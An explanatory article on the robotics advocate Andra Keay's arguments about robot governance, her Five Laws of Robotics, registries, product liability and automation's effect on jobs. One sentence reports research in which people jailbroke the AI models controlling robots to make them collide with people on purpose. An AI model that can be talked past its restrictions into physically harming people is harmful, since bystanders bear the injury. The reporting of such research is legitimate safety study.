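# Andra Keay on robots, jobs, law and embodied AI

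## Who is Andra Keay, and from what position does she write about robots?

Andra Keay is the managing director of Silicon Valley Robotics, a non-profit industry association whose members build and sell robots. She co-founded Robohub, a news site on robotics research, founded the network Women in Robotics, and writes the newsletter *Robots & Startups*. In essays, talks and newsletters since 2014, she has argued about who should govern robots, who should be responsible for the harm they cause, how automation changes work, and whether humanoid robots are ready for factories and homes.

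Four terms recur in those arguments. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot or vehicle; companies also sell it as "physical AI". In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) contrast it with "virtual AI" and name physical harm among its risks. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Product liability is the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm that a defective product causes. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly, including when something fails. One example is an emergency stop that still cuts the power after the main computer has frozen.

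### Career and interests

Keay came to robotics from culture and media more than from engineering. She was a robot hobbyist, science and technology educator and film-maker before earning a master's degree in human-robot culture from the University of Sydney in 2011, according to *Andra Keay*, her O'Reilly contributor profile. The Lifeboat Foundation says she started Women in Robotics because she was interested in diversity and representation in the field. Her media background shows in *AI Ethics*, an essay for the chip designer Arm, in which Keay (2020) proposed testing any ethics statement with the questions journalists learn to ask, beginning with who made the decision and who has to live with it.

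At a San Francisco event in 2026, Keay described how she got started in robotics. Louis Lehot, a lawyer, and Vitaly Golomb, an investor, heard her and wrote up the story in Foley's *From Punchline to Platform*. She arrived in Silicon Valley at the end of 2010 looking for a technology to bet on for twenty years, and picked robotics. Thirty companies came to her first gathering, and mapping the rest of the region brought her count to sixty. Investors told her that hardware was too hard. By 2015 she was tracking about $1 billion of venture investment in robotics worldwide, which in hindsight was probably half the true figure.

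She therefore speaks for an industry whose growth she promotes. INKtalks' *Andra Keay* says the association's purpose is to support the innovation and commercialisation of robotics, and describes Keay as a mentor, investor and adviser to start-ups. In *Robots & Startups* in the autumn of 2026, Keay announced product launches by member companies, counted the sector's funding rounds month by month and published a special offer from CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. An earlier issue, *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover* (2026), invited investors to join a database of start-ups seeking money, promising "great robotics deal flow". She is also one of two general chairs of the main scientific conference on humanoid robots, which opens in Santa Clara on December 6, 2026. Her association benefits from more robots and more money for them, and the firms she might criticise include the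 ones she represents.

She does criticise the industry's conduct. In the 2020 essay she wrote that many white papers on AI ethics stop short of action and can look like "corporate theater", and that the entrepreneur who "moves fast and breaks things" does nobody any good. In September 2026 she titled a newsletter "The untenable business model of complicated robot pets". A trade association can accept much of this criticism. In 2020 she argued that a new industry advances when its companies deal early with reliability and accountability, and one remedy she offered was industry awards for firms that behave well. Her proposal that robots carry visible registration numbers would require more, since somebody would have to fit the numbers and keep the register.

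### Which statements count as hers

Keay's signed essays are the best evidence of her views, because in them she gives reasons and makes recommendations. The newsletters also carry her name, but much of their content comes from other sources. The title of *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover*, for example, states the opinion of Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The newsletter's seven lessons for founders, including the advice to befriend regulators, come from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. Keay gives her own view in a few lines, saying that she enjoyed Wooldridge's book on game theory and found current work on "mechanism design", the study of how to choose the rules under which parties meet, "far more hopeful". Dozens of links follow without commentary.

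Keay's short comments on links she shares show her leanings but offer little evidence for them. In *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?*, she commended the founder of the humanoid start-up K-Scale for closing it while he could still pay his team and early customers. Keay (2025) shared a paywalled article with a few remarks, including a prediction that industry would find certain robots more affordable than the article suggested.

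Interviews, such as one with Simpleweb on how she came to the field, give her own words in answer to an interviewer's questions. Reports of her talks need more care. The Foley report spells her first name "Andrea" through most of the text. It quotes two words of her response to a forecast of humanoid numbers ("no way"), then gives a much lower figure without quotation marks, so it is unclear whether the figure is Keay's or the reporters'. Another reason for care is that Golomb manages a fund that invests in embodied AI.

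### The 2014 essay on robot policy

Keay's fullest statement on who should govern robots responds to a proposal by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. *The case for a federal robotics commission*, his 2014 paper for the Brookings think tank, opens with Toyota customers who alleged that their cars had accelerated on their own. The US highway safety agency lacked the expertise to say whether software was to blame, so the government turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo did not think that borrowing space engineers could work in the long run.

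In his account, robots raise connected problems. They join data to a body, which makes them "software that can touch you". They also show emergent behaviour, which is useful behaviour their operators could not anticipate. Criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) assign blame by intent and foreseeability, so emergent behaviour could leave victims with no perpetrator. People also react to robots socially, as though a person were present. Agencies deal with these problems separately and learn little from one another. Nevada's first driverless-car law, in 2011, defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it included ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to repeal it and write another definition. The Federal Aviation Administration saw drones as a safety matter and began to consider privacy only under heavy outside pressure.

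Calo proposed a modest commission in which a handful of engineers would work with experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise agencies and legislators, bring interested parties together, and file briefs in court cases that depend on complex software and hardware. It would not write rules for robots, at least at first, and he thought a general enforcement regime "highly undesirable" so early. He conceded that existing bodies, such as the White House science office or the national standards institute, could in theory house this expertise. But each serves a particular subject or audience, and he expected that scattering knowledge among them would make less sense as robotics grew.

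Keay took up the proposal that September in Robohub's *A call for debate on robot policy* (2014). She summarises Calo with approval but argues that "One central agency is insufficient", because robots have uses in almost every domain and several bodies will always have to govern them. She suggests that "central information points" such as Brookings or Robohub may be the answer. Her underlying complaint is that policy rests on poor information, and her main example is a Pew survey on robots and jobs whose respondents mostly knew little about robotics. She also asks whether lawyers are the right people to define the scope of robot policy, though she exempts Calo, who had spent years talking with robotics researchers and businesses.

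Keay ends with four recommendations. First, she proposes a global think tank on robot policy, which she prefers to both regulation and the precautionary principle, a default rule against using robots in particular settings. Second, she wants the US chief technology officer and counterparts abroad to make robotics a strategic concern, because the push to work across departments has to come from the top. Third, she wants a US robotics commission "while robotics is an emerging field", perhaps as a division of NASA. Fourth, she wants funders to support cross-disciplinary organisations that host informed debate, since most grants are tied to one place or one discipline.

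These positions are more compatible than they first appear, because an agency can be insufficient and still worth having. However, her objection to one agency governing robots largely does not apply to Calo's proposal, in which the aviation, highway and drug regulators would keep their powers and the commission would advise them. Keay reports this correctly in the middle of her summary, but at the end she says Calo wants a commission to "take charge" of early legal and policy infrastructure. Her objection applies only to that stronger body. If the commission is advisory, she and Calo want much the same thing.

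Calo and Keay differ over NASA. Calo sees the Toyota affair as a reason to stop relying on the agency and start from scratch with a new mandate. Keay sees NASA as already stepping in to bridge the gap between research bodies and regulators, and would build on that. She does not explain why a space agency would be good at understanding the effects of robots "at all levels of society", the task she sets the commission.

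The essay's more serious gap is that her recommendations don't settle who has the power to decide when well-informed agencies disagree, or what happens to a company that ignores good advice. They would produce knowledge, attention and money for debate. The funding recommendation also fits Robohub rather closely, since it is a cross-disciplinary organisation with global reach, and Keay openly calls herself "certainly biased" about the site. Her later writing pays more attention to enforcement. In the 2020 essay she was campaigning for a global network of ombudspersons who would hear complaints from ordinary people, collect evidence and hold offenders to account under local rules. An October 2026 headline in her newsletter describes enforcement as "the real deal" in robot safety.

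### Whether such a commission exists in 2026

The United States still has no federal robotics commission of the kind Calo and Keay described, but bills in Congress would create a different one. Demaitre (2026) reported in *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress* that three House members introduced their bill in February 2026 and four senators, two from each party, introduced theirs in June. Neither bill appears to have become law.

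The U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) would create an 18-member Commission on American Leadership in Robotics, with twelve members chosen by congressional leaders and six by the president. The commission would advise Congress and the president, deliver a final report within two years and close 18 months after that, whereas Calo wanted a lasting store of expertise that agencies and courts could draw on. The bill directs the commission to study competitiveness, supply chains, foreign policies, investment and the workforce. The commission could consider privacy, injury and liability only under a clause that lets it add other matters. Members would need expertise in robotics, its applications or its effects on competitiveness, but none would have to know law or social science, which leaves out most of the cross-disciplinary understanding for which Keay wanted a commission.

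Industry supports the bill. The chief executive of Agility, which makes humanoids, told Demaitre's publication that she hoped the Senate would move swiftly. Keay announces Agility's launches as those of a Silicon Valley Robotics company. A private body with a similar name already exists, the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing. It is an initiative of the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, and SCSP (2026) published its preliminary report in October. According to the report, the United States is ahead in robotics innovation, but its present course will not give it the lead in physical AI.

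The US government deals with robots one measure at a time, an approach Calo called "piecemeal" in 2014. In July 2026 it banned humanoid robots made abroad, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that in October President Trump declared robot imports a threat to national security and ordered talks, with tariffs possible after 180 days.

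AI policy institutes now do some of the work that Keay had in mind for the think tank. Perlo and colleagues' paper on policy for embodied AI has co-authors from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tony Blair Institute. Keay may not count this as a success, because by 2020 she was worried that AI policy had absorbed robotics.

### Robots as an early warning for AI

In the 2020 essay, Keay complains that recent AI regulations and policies treat robotics as a mere subset of AI. She agrees that robotics "is simply embodied AI" and inherits all of AI's issues, but argues that a body turns some of the ethical issues into dangerous safety issues. She therefore thinks robotics can serve, like a canary in a coal mine, as "an early warning system for significant threats".

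Keay's own example is identification. A hospital or supermarket may run several robots from different makers, none with a distinguishing mark. Someone injured by one of them cannot say which machine it was, or whether somebody had hacked it. Victims of anonymous programs that do damage online are just as unsure whom to blame. People tolerate that uncertainty online, but would be less willing to accept it after a physical injury such as a broken foot. In this case, robots do make a general problem of AI more urgent, and regulators could immediately try putting a number on each robot's side.

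The law also supports the argument. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow challenged Calo to name a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo answered with the economic loss doctrine, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial harm from a faulty product. If a word processor freezes and destroys an important document, the document's owner generally cannot sue the software company. The maker cannot use that defence if a glitch causes physical injury, so the same kind of coding error that has no legal consequence on a screen can lead to a product liability case in a robot. A federal law likewise protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users do, but Calo doubted that it would protect a robot app store if a drone app hurt someone.

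The weak part is the word "early", because AI without a body has often done its harm before any robot could give a warning. A canary helps miners because it breathes the same air and collapses first. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Calo's paper discusses, the stock market lost a significant share of its value within minutes, and four years later he saw the regulator as no closer to a solution for high-speed automated trading. Calo can treat trading algorithms as a robotics problem because his definition covers systems that act on the world "directly" as well as physically. Keay ties robotics to a body, so by her definition the crash was a harm that came without a warning from robots. Calo also lists privacy, security and hate speech among the harms that society has tolerated from networked software, and these three became serious without robots.

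Not every robot accident has a lesson for other AI. A robot may fall on a bystander because of a faulty ankle joint, for example. Keay's claim holds for problems that robots and software share and that a body makes harder to ignore. This gives her a sound reason to want separate attention for robots, but it doesn't justify regulators waiting until a robot hurts someone to examine the software.

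## What rules does she propose for robots, and who would answer for harm?

Keay's rules are the Five Laws of Robotics, guidelines for the people who design, sell and use robots. In the latest version, from Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), robots should not kill, should obey the law, and should be good products, truthful and identifiable. She expects existing law to provide most of the regulation and is not asking legislators to enact the five laws. She also makes five practical proposals, beginning with a register of robots.

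### From the EPSRC principles to the Five Laws

The laws restate the EPSRC Principles of Robotics. In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. The group drafted five rules for designers, builders and users of robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal wording and in a looser one for the public. Keay has reworded the rules at least three times:

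| Subject | EPSRC, public version | Keay, 2017 | Keay, 2020 | Keay, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Do not design robots as weapons, except for national security | Do not design a robot as a weapon | No killer robots | Robots should not kill |
| Law | Design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy | Comply with existing law, including privacy law | Robots should (be designed to) obey the law | Robots should obey the law |
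| Quality | Design robots to be safe and secure, like other products | Safe, reliable and honest about capabilities | Robots should (be designed to) be good products | Robots should be good products |
| Honesty | Do not exploit vulnerable users through an illusion of emotions and intent | Do not exploit people through an illusion of emotion and agency | Robots should be transparent in operation | Robots should be truthful |
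| Identity | People should be able to find out who is responsible | People should be able to find out who is responsible | Robots should be identifiable | Robots should be identifiable |

Keay's 2017 version, in the O'Reilly podcast interview *Andra Keay on robots crossing the chasm*, stays close to the British text. Later versions are easier to remember but less clear about who has the duty. The 2020 version puts the words "be designed to" in brackets, and the 2023 version omits them. Without those words, "Robots should obey the law" sounds like an order to a machine, which is the reading the British group most wanted to prevent.

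That reading comes from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws bind the robot itself. An Asimov robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. Boden and colleagues object that no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what instructions mean. Their main objection is that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law must apply to the humans who design and use them.

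Keay writes that Asimov, like many of his contemporaries, thought it possible to define effective rules of behaviour for all robots. She does not, but she kept the word "laws" because the public thinks of Asimov anyway. In *Making good robots* (Keay, 2017), a notice for a conference talk, she describes the laws as design guidelines and says that the builders of robots have a responsibility to consider all the social consequences.

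If a child ran in front of a delivery robot, Asimov's first law would require the robot to foresee the danger and prevent it. Keay's laws would require the maker to fit good brakes and the operator to maintain them, and if the brakes failed, a court could ask what those people had done. Some researchers have since returned to built-in rules by writing "constitutions" for the AI models that control robots. But these rules can fail, so someone outside the machine still has to answer for the harm. Perlo and colleagues also describe research in which people "jailbroke" such robots, getting round the model's restrictions, and could make them collide with people on purpose.

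### What each law asks

The British rule on weapons makes an exception for national security. Keay's 2023 version allows lawful exceptions for both defence forces and first responders. She cited a California proposal to fine people who build or modify weaponised robots. She did not name the bill, but her description fits the one covered in CalMatters' *AB 79* (2023). That bill proposed fines of $1,000 to $5,000, with exemptions for military contractors and for police forces with approval from their elected governing body. The bill died in committee twelve days after her essay appeared.

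A successor bill with lower fines of $100 to $2,000 reached the governor, who vetoed it (CalMatters, *AB 2681*, 2024). In *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom supported the bill's aim but objected that it would stop police from using remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force. The next bill, SB 93, met this objection by exempting government employees at work. It also dropped the ban on making armed robots, leaving only a ban on operating them. A Senate committee held the bill in May 2025 and it failed in February 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 93*, 2026), so none of the three bills became law.

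**Obeying the law.** Boden and colleagues point out that designers are not lawyers, and the best design for a task may conflict with somebody's rights. A care robot that sends medical data to a hospital day and night may be useful, but its patient has a right to privacy and to refuse treatment. Keay adds that firms have a commercial reason to comply, because court cases and insurance claims against careless firms would damage the reputation of every robotics company.

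**Good products.** The British group asked for safety and security. Keay also wants robots to be reliable and to do what their makers claim, and in 2017 she said that many companies were stretching their claims "way too much". Brooks, who has worked in the field for almost five decades, writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance "makes a promise" about what it can do and how smart it is. By that standard, a robot with a human face and hands can mislead buyers by raising their expectations, even if its maker makes no false claims.

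Boden and colleagues found the truthfulness rule the hardest to word. In their example, an owner grows attached to a robot pet, and the manufacturer then says the pet has needs that cost money. They accept that a robot may give an impression of real intelligence, as long as people can find out what it really is. Keay extends the protection from vulnerable users to everyone. Her examples include robots that claim to be a person's friend, speak in a human voice as though someone were there, or don't disclose that other people may listen to the conversation later.

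Her short version, that robots should not lie, is stricter than the British rule and harder to apply. A toy dog that whimpers when its owner leaves is not literally truthful, but it doesn't necessarily exploit anyone. Perlo and colleagues mention that Amazon's Alexa already lies about whether Santa Claus exists. Keay's 2020 word, "transparent", suits these cases better because transparency depends on whether the user can find out the truth.

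**Identification.** In 2023 Keay wanted people to be able to find out who owns or operates any robot they meet, even one they only pass on the sidewalk. The semi-legal British wording refers instead to "the person with legal responsibility", who may be somebody else. Someone hurt by a robot could therefore know its owner or operator and still not know who is legally responsible.

### Her five proposals

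Keay has read most of the published codes of robot and AI ethics, and calls most of them "ethical hand wringing" that accomplishes nothing. She says they ignore what the goals are, who would be responsible and how to make progress. In her essay for Arm, she cites a PwC study of 59 such documents. More than 75 percent of them mention accountability, but she complains that this refers to the accountability of the robot or the AI, and that nobody holds the principles themselves to account. She thinks a useful code needs calls to action and measures of success.

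The Five Laws have neither, so by her own test they depend on the five proposals. She published these in *Why we need a robot registry* (Robohub, 2020) and repeated them almost unchanged in 2023.

Keay proposes that robots in public spaces carry a licence plate linked to a database of owners and operators. The British group had already suggested a register like the one for cars, in which the state records a responsible keeper, and considered visible bar codes. Keay turns those suggestions into a definite demand but does not say who would keep the database.

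Some American states had adopted parts of this before she proposed it. The Florida House of Representatives' *Personal delivery devices*, from the 2017 statutes, requires every delivery robot to carry a unique number and its operator's name and contact details. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Personal delivery device equipment* requires the owner's name instead. Maryland requires a number and a way to identify the operator but, according to Justia's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022), lets delivery robots run without registration.

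Washington State comes closer to a real registry. Its law, published by the Washington State Legislature, requires a marker on the robot, a registered agent in the state and a yearly self-certification form. The state licensing department keeps the forms, which list the device numbers, but the public must file a disclosure request to see them because they contain personal information (Association of Washington Cities, 2019). Companies must also report incidents to the police and the department. None of these delivery-robot laws covers the hospital and supermarket robots in Keay's 2020 example.

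China has gone further with humanoids. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (Zhou, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes a new standard that gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code. Every humanoid sold or used in the country must be registered in a product information system. A repairer needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. By June 2026, more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had codes. The scheme tracks a robot from factory to recycling, so it is likely to help investigators and manufacturers more than a passer-by who wants to identify it.

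**Algorithmic transparency.** Companies would publish model cards, short documents describing how they trained an AI model, what they tested and where it should operate. Benchmarks, or standard tests, would let buyers compare the results. A hospital could check whether anyone had tested a robot in crowded corridors. Perlo and colleagues also recommend model cards, as part of compulsory certification, but found in 2025 that few benchmarks for embodied AI existed. Without benchmarks, a card contains little more than the maker's own account of its product.

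Keay proposes **independent ethical review boards**, modeled on the biotech industry. A board could consider whether a company should sell a particular robot at all, such as a companion for people with dementia, as well as whether the robot is safe. University ethics committees already review experiments on human participants in this way, but they do not decide what a company may sell. In the European Union, outside bodies test machines, but only against safety rules. Keay does not say who would appoint the boards or whether they could stop a launch. If companies chose and paid their own reviewers, the boards would have little independence.

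The network of ombudspeople that Keay was campaigning for in 2020 could take up complaints too small for a lawsuit, such as a robot that keeps blocking a wheelchair ramp. She argued for it because jurisdiction over new technology is often uncertain and evidence of problems is scarce. Washington's incident reports supply some evidence, but they come from the companies. Her description of the job has become milder. In the Arm essay, the network would hold people accountable for bad practice, while in 2023 the ombudspeople would "liaise" between the public, policymakers and the industry.

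Awards for good robots are the proposal Keay could carry out herself, and Silicon Valley Robotics announced its first winners in 2020. The judges considered responsible design as well as technical innovation and commercial success. She argues that standards and certification take a long time to do properly, while awards and case studies can start a discussion at once. Awards might encourage careful firms, but careless firms can choose not to enter, and an industry association is an awkward judge of its own industry.

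Only the registry would plainly need the force of law, and governments have come closer to adopting it than any of her other proposals. Keay does not suggest how to measure its success, but an obvious measure is how often an injured person can find the operator.

### A pedestrian with a broken ankle

Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's ankle while turning on a crowded pavement, then drives away. If it has no identification plate, the pedestrian can describe only a white box on wheels and perhaps a logo. A Florida plate shows a device number, the operator's name and contact details. A Washington plate also shows the address of the agent who handles incidents in the state.

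The operator is the easiest party to pursue. It would be negligent if it had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by sending the robot out with worn brakes. The statute published by the Florida Senate allows a delivery robot on the pavement only while its operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. If nobody was doing either, the operator broke that rule, which strengthens the pedestrian's case.

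A claim against the manufacturer would rest on product liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) sets out the three kinds of defect that American law recognises. A badly fitted brake would be a manufacturing defect, and a sensor mounted too high to detect feet would be a design defect. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings, such as a manual that omits the robot's poor vision in rain.

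The software supplier is harder to hold responsible. Its navigation program may have classified the ankle as a shadow, but the plate does not show who supplied the program or which version was running. American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product. The supplier might argue that the manufacturer installed the program on unsuitable hardware, and the manufacturer might reply that an update caused the fault.

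Keay raised this difficulty in the 2017 interview, asking "Who does own or control a robot?" and wondering whether it was the software, the hardware, the user or the builder. A registry identifies an owner or operator for the pedestrian to approach, but does not divide the liability between that party and the others. Boden and colleagues accepted this. They expected designers and users to share the blame in some cases under existing legal rules, and thought of a register as "a place to start".

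Dividing the blame requires evidence of what happened inside the robot. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that record sensor data and, if possible, the system's reasoning in the minutes before an accident. They add that the recorder itself creates a privacy risk. The head of China's humanoid standards committee similarly told Xinhua that without reliable, real-time data, it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. A registration plate would not show whether somebody had hacked the robot, although Keay gave the risk of hacking as a reason for registration.

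### The same accident in the European Union

European law will soon make part of the pedestrian's case easier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Robots already on the market by then stay under the older rules.

The directive counts software as a product. If the manufacturer built a defective navigation program into the robot, both the manufacturer and the software company are liable, and the pedestrian can claim the full sum from either. The one that pays can then try to recover money from the other. But a small software firm can agree with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer will not try to recover money from it. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer is liable as well.

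The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive offers several kinds of help:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the company fails to comply.
- It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
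- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the pedestrian need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Showing that the fault was introduced later, by a software update under the company's control, is not a defense. If a defect in the robot contributed to the accident, a hacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability.

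The directive also provides a partial substitute for a registry. If the pedestrian cannot identify a liable company in the Union, a distributor that fails to name one within a month of being asked becomes liable itself. But the pedestrian must first know whose robot it was to find the distributor, so a plate would still help.

A delivery company that only uses the robot is not on the directive's list of liable parties. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it and put it back into service. Otherwise the pedestrian has to prove fault under national law, without the directive's presumptions. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and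 Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The new European rules therefore do least to help the pedestrian sue the operator, whose name would be on Keay's plate.

### Whether existing law is enough

Keay's laws are based on the assumption that most of the necessary rules already exist. In 2017 she said that "in many cases, we have an existing legal framework" that defines what society accepts, and that designers who follow her guidelines will fit within it. *Law Proofing the Future* partly supports her, arguing that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for dealing with harm by AI-driven products. These tools work when a court can trace an accident to something a person did or failed to do, but less well when nobody can tell whether the cause was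 a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between several systems.

Other assessments are less confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether present liability law can deal with harm from general-purpose AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026), by the British law firm Hill Dickinson, treats present law as only partly settling whether the manufacturer, operator or software provider is liable, and advises businesses to settle the question in their contracts. Contracts can decide which company ultimately pays, but under the new European directive they cannot reduce what a company owes the injured person.

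Perlo and colleagues go furthest, finding existing policy insufficient for embodied AI and calling the liability rules "muddy". They ask who is at fault if a customer gave the robot its last instruction, one company supplied its new AI model and another built its body years earlier. They also worry that relying strictly on product liability could deter companies from making useful robots, because nobody knows how courts will apply old rules to autonomous machines.

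Keay's reliance on existing law works fairly well for the broken ankle. The pedestrian has someone to sue in either place, and the new directive fills several of the gaps that Perlo and colleagues describe. Existing law works less well for preventing the accident, since liability begins with an injury. Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require robots to pass safety tests before they are used in public. Keay also wants safe products and benchmarks, but none of her five proposals would keep an untested robot off the pavement.

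They also point to a British law that could make her registry more useful. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, which takes on legal liability while a vehicle drives itself. If delivery robots needed such an entity and had its name on their plates, the pedestrian would know whom to claim from without first working out whether the brakes, the software or the operator had failed.

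## What does she expect robots to do to work and daily life?

Keay expects robots to take over work that is dull or hard to staff, and to change society slowly. She does not expect them to cause mass unemployment. Her larger worry, which she set out in 2017, is that automation will leave many people doing piecemeal work monitored by software. Her views on jobs from 2015 and 2016 survive mostly as one-line comments on articles she shared, so the reasons for them come from later talks and interviews.

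### Three centuries of failed forecasts

In *Hasta la vista, employment*, Keay (2015) remarked that people had been predicting technological unemployment for almost 300 years "and it hasn't happened yet". She made a fuller case in October 2025, in a debate at a robotics conference in China. AIhub's *What's coming up at IROS2025* (2025) lists the debate's subject as "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?"

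Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who moderated the debate, recounts her argument in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* She argued that American unemployment has stayed roughly level for a century, through the arrival of the car, the airplane, the computer and the cell phone. Cars put buggy drivers out of work, she said, but created jobs in road-building, fuel and motels. About 80 percent of the 3,000 people attending rejected the proposition beforehand and 90 percent afterwards, a shift Goldberg credits particularly to Keay's argument.

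The historical record is evidence against predicting mass unemployment merely because a machine is new. But the unemployment rate leaves out displaced workers who stop looking for work, and it does not measure pay. Keay also told O'Reilly in 2017 that the car took thirty years to reshape cities and suburbs. A 45-year-old blacksmith who lost his work to the car could not have waited that long for one of the new jobs it created, such as motel work.

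In *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots*, the forecasting group RethinkX draws the opposite lesson from the car, comparing people to the horses it replaced. Drivers and blacksmiths found new work because they could do things an engine couldn't, while horses had little else to offer. We can't rule this out from history, because no earlier machine could do most of what a person does. But the comparison holds only if robots can do that, and Goldberg says humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Keay's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for 2050, the date by which the debaters were asking whether humanoids would replace most workers, according to Nautilus.

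Others make bolder claims in material that carries her name. The organisers of ICRA's *Impact and Financial Return on Humanoid Investment* (2026), a panel she joined in June 2026, promised in their description that humanoids will serve "infinite human wants". They also invoked the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to share out. When Keay shared an article called *Why Robots Will Be The Biggest Job Creators In World History* (Keay, 2015), she placed it on "the techno-optimist side" of the debate without saying whether she agreed.

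### The Pew survey

In a 2014 essay for Robohub, Keay criticised a survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, that included a question on AI and robotics. By her account, Pew approached more than 12,000 people, drawn from its earlier reports, mailing lists and subscribers, and 1,896 answered that question. Of those respondents, 48 percent expected robots and software to displace significant numbers of blue- and white-collar workers, and many of them feared greater inequality and social breakdown. Keay objected that very few respondents had "more than a glancing knowledge of robotics", and dismissed the findings as popular opinion with no basis in fact.

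Keay was right about the sample. Pew counted the opinions of volunteers, and calling them "experts" implied a knowledge of robots that many lacked. But predicting job losses takes more than knowledge of robotics. A roboticist can judge whether a machine will soon be able to pack boxes. Whether the packers lose their jobs also depends on their wages, the price of the machine, how much more people buy once delivery gets cheaper, and what other work is available nearby. Keay did not mention the absence of economists, who study these factors.

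The 2025 debate had the opposite weakness. Its audience knew robots well, but many changed their vote because of an argument about unemployment statistics. By the standard Keay applied to Pew, the vote is good evidence of what robots can do but much poorer evidence of what will happen to jobs.

The Journalist's Resource describes Pew's respondents as "deeply divided" about the following decade, with no consensus that disaster was coming. In 2022, Fortune reported nearly five million more job openings than unemployed people in the United States. The decade is now over, and Goldberg puts American unemployment at about 4 percent. The pessimists were wrong about mass unemployment by the mid-2020s, but this doesn't show that they were wrong because they were ignorant of robotics.

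### Robots, software and the people beside them

In *The Future of Jobs*, Keay (2016) shared a World Economic Forum report and complained that robotics "gets a bad rap for what are primarily computer automation changes". Recent evidence supports her, since it links a decline in jobs to AI software rather than robots. Nautilus cites a November 2025 study that found a 16 percent decline in certain entry-level positions since the release of ChatGPT. This matches *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which used American payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The paper found a relative decline among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development.

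Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in 2026 to refocus on AI, according to Nautilus, but a company can name AI as the reason for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

Keay's distinction will be harder to maintain as the same kinds of AI model start to run both office software and machines. Some job losses do involve robots. Amazon has a million of them, and The Week's *The robot revolution* cites a New York Times report, based on internal documents, that the company is on track to replace about 600,000 jobs. Amazon could reach that number by dismissing workers, by hiring fewer as it grows, or both.

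Keay's least developed view is that robots add most value when they work beside people. It appears as the title of a link, *Robots add real value when working with humans, not replacing them* (Keay, 2016). Her own comment below the link is a sentence fragment about subtle shifts in work and in what is valuable. In the O'Reilly interview, she explained that newer "collaborative" robots are safe enough to work near people without a closed cell around them. People and robots can therefore share a workspace, but this doesn't determine how many people will keep working there.

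The Week describes a metal-fabrication company in Ohio whose employees supervise 13 robot arms. Its chief executive says the arms make tricky aluminum welds two to six times as fast as a person. If orders grow as fast as output, the company needs as many people as before. If they don't, it needs fewer, even though every remaining employee works "with" a robot. In *The Future Is Rosie?*, Riek and Irani (2025) accordingly reject the promise of "augmenting rather than automating", along with four other common arguments for automation.

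RethinkX's *What will happen to all the jobs* (2026) predicts that humanoids will begin with dangerous, boring and hard-to-fill tasks, creating a false impression that they only improve existing jobs. Early success alongside human workers would therefore fit both this view and Keay's, and wouldn't show which is right.

### Where labour is scarce

According to the Foley report of her 2026 talk, robots fail when companies use them for low-margin automation and succeed where labour is "scarce, expensive, regulated, or impossible to attract". The examples include transporting blood samples and industrial work that nobody under thirty wants.

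Farming was her main example in 2017. She told O'Reilly that Australian farmers were on average within five years of retirement and that most had sent their children to university. Australia and New Zealand had also lost their "cheap, seasonal labor", she said, and the world would have to double its food production by 2040 without doubling its farmland.

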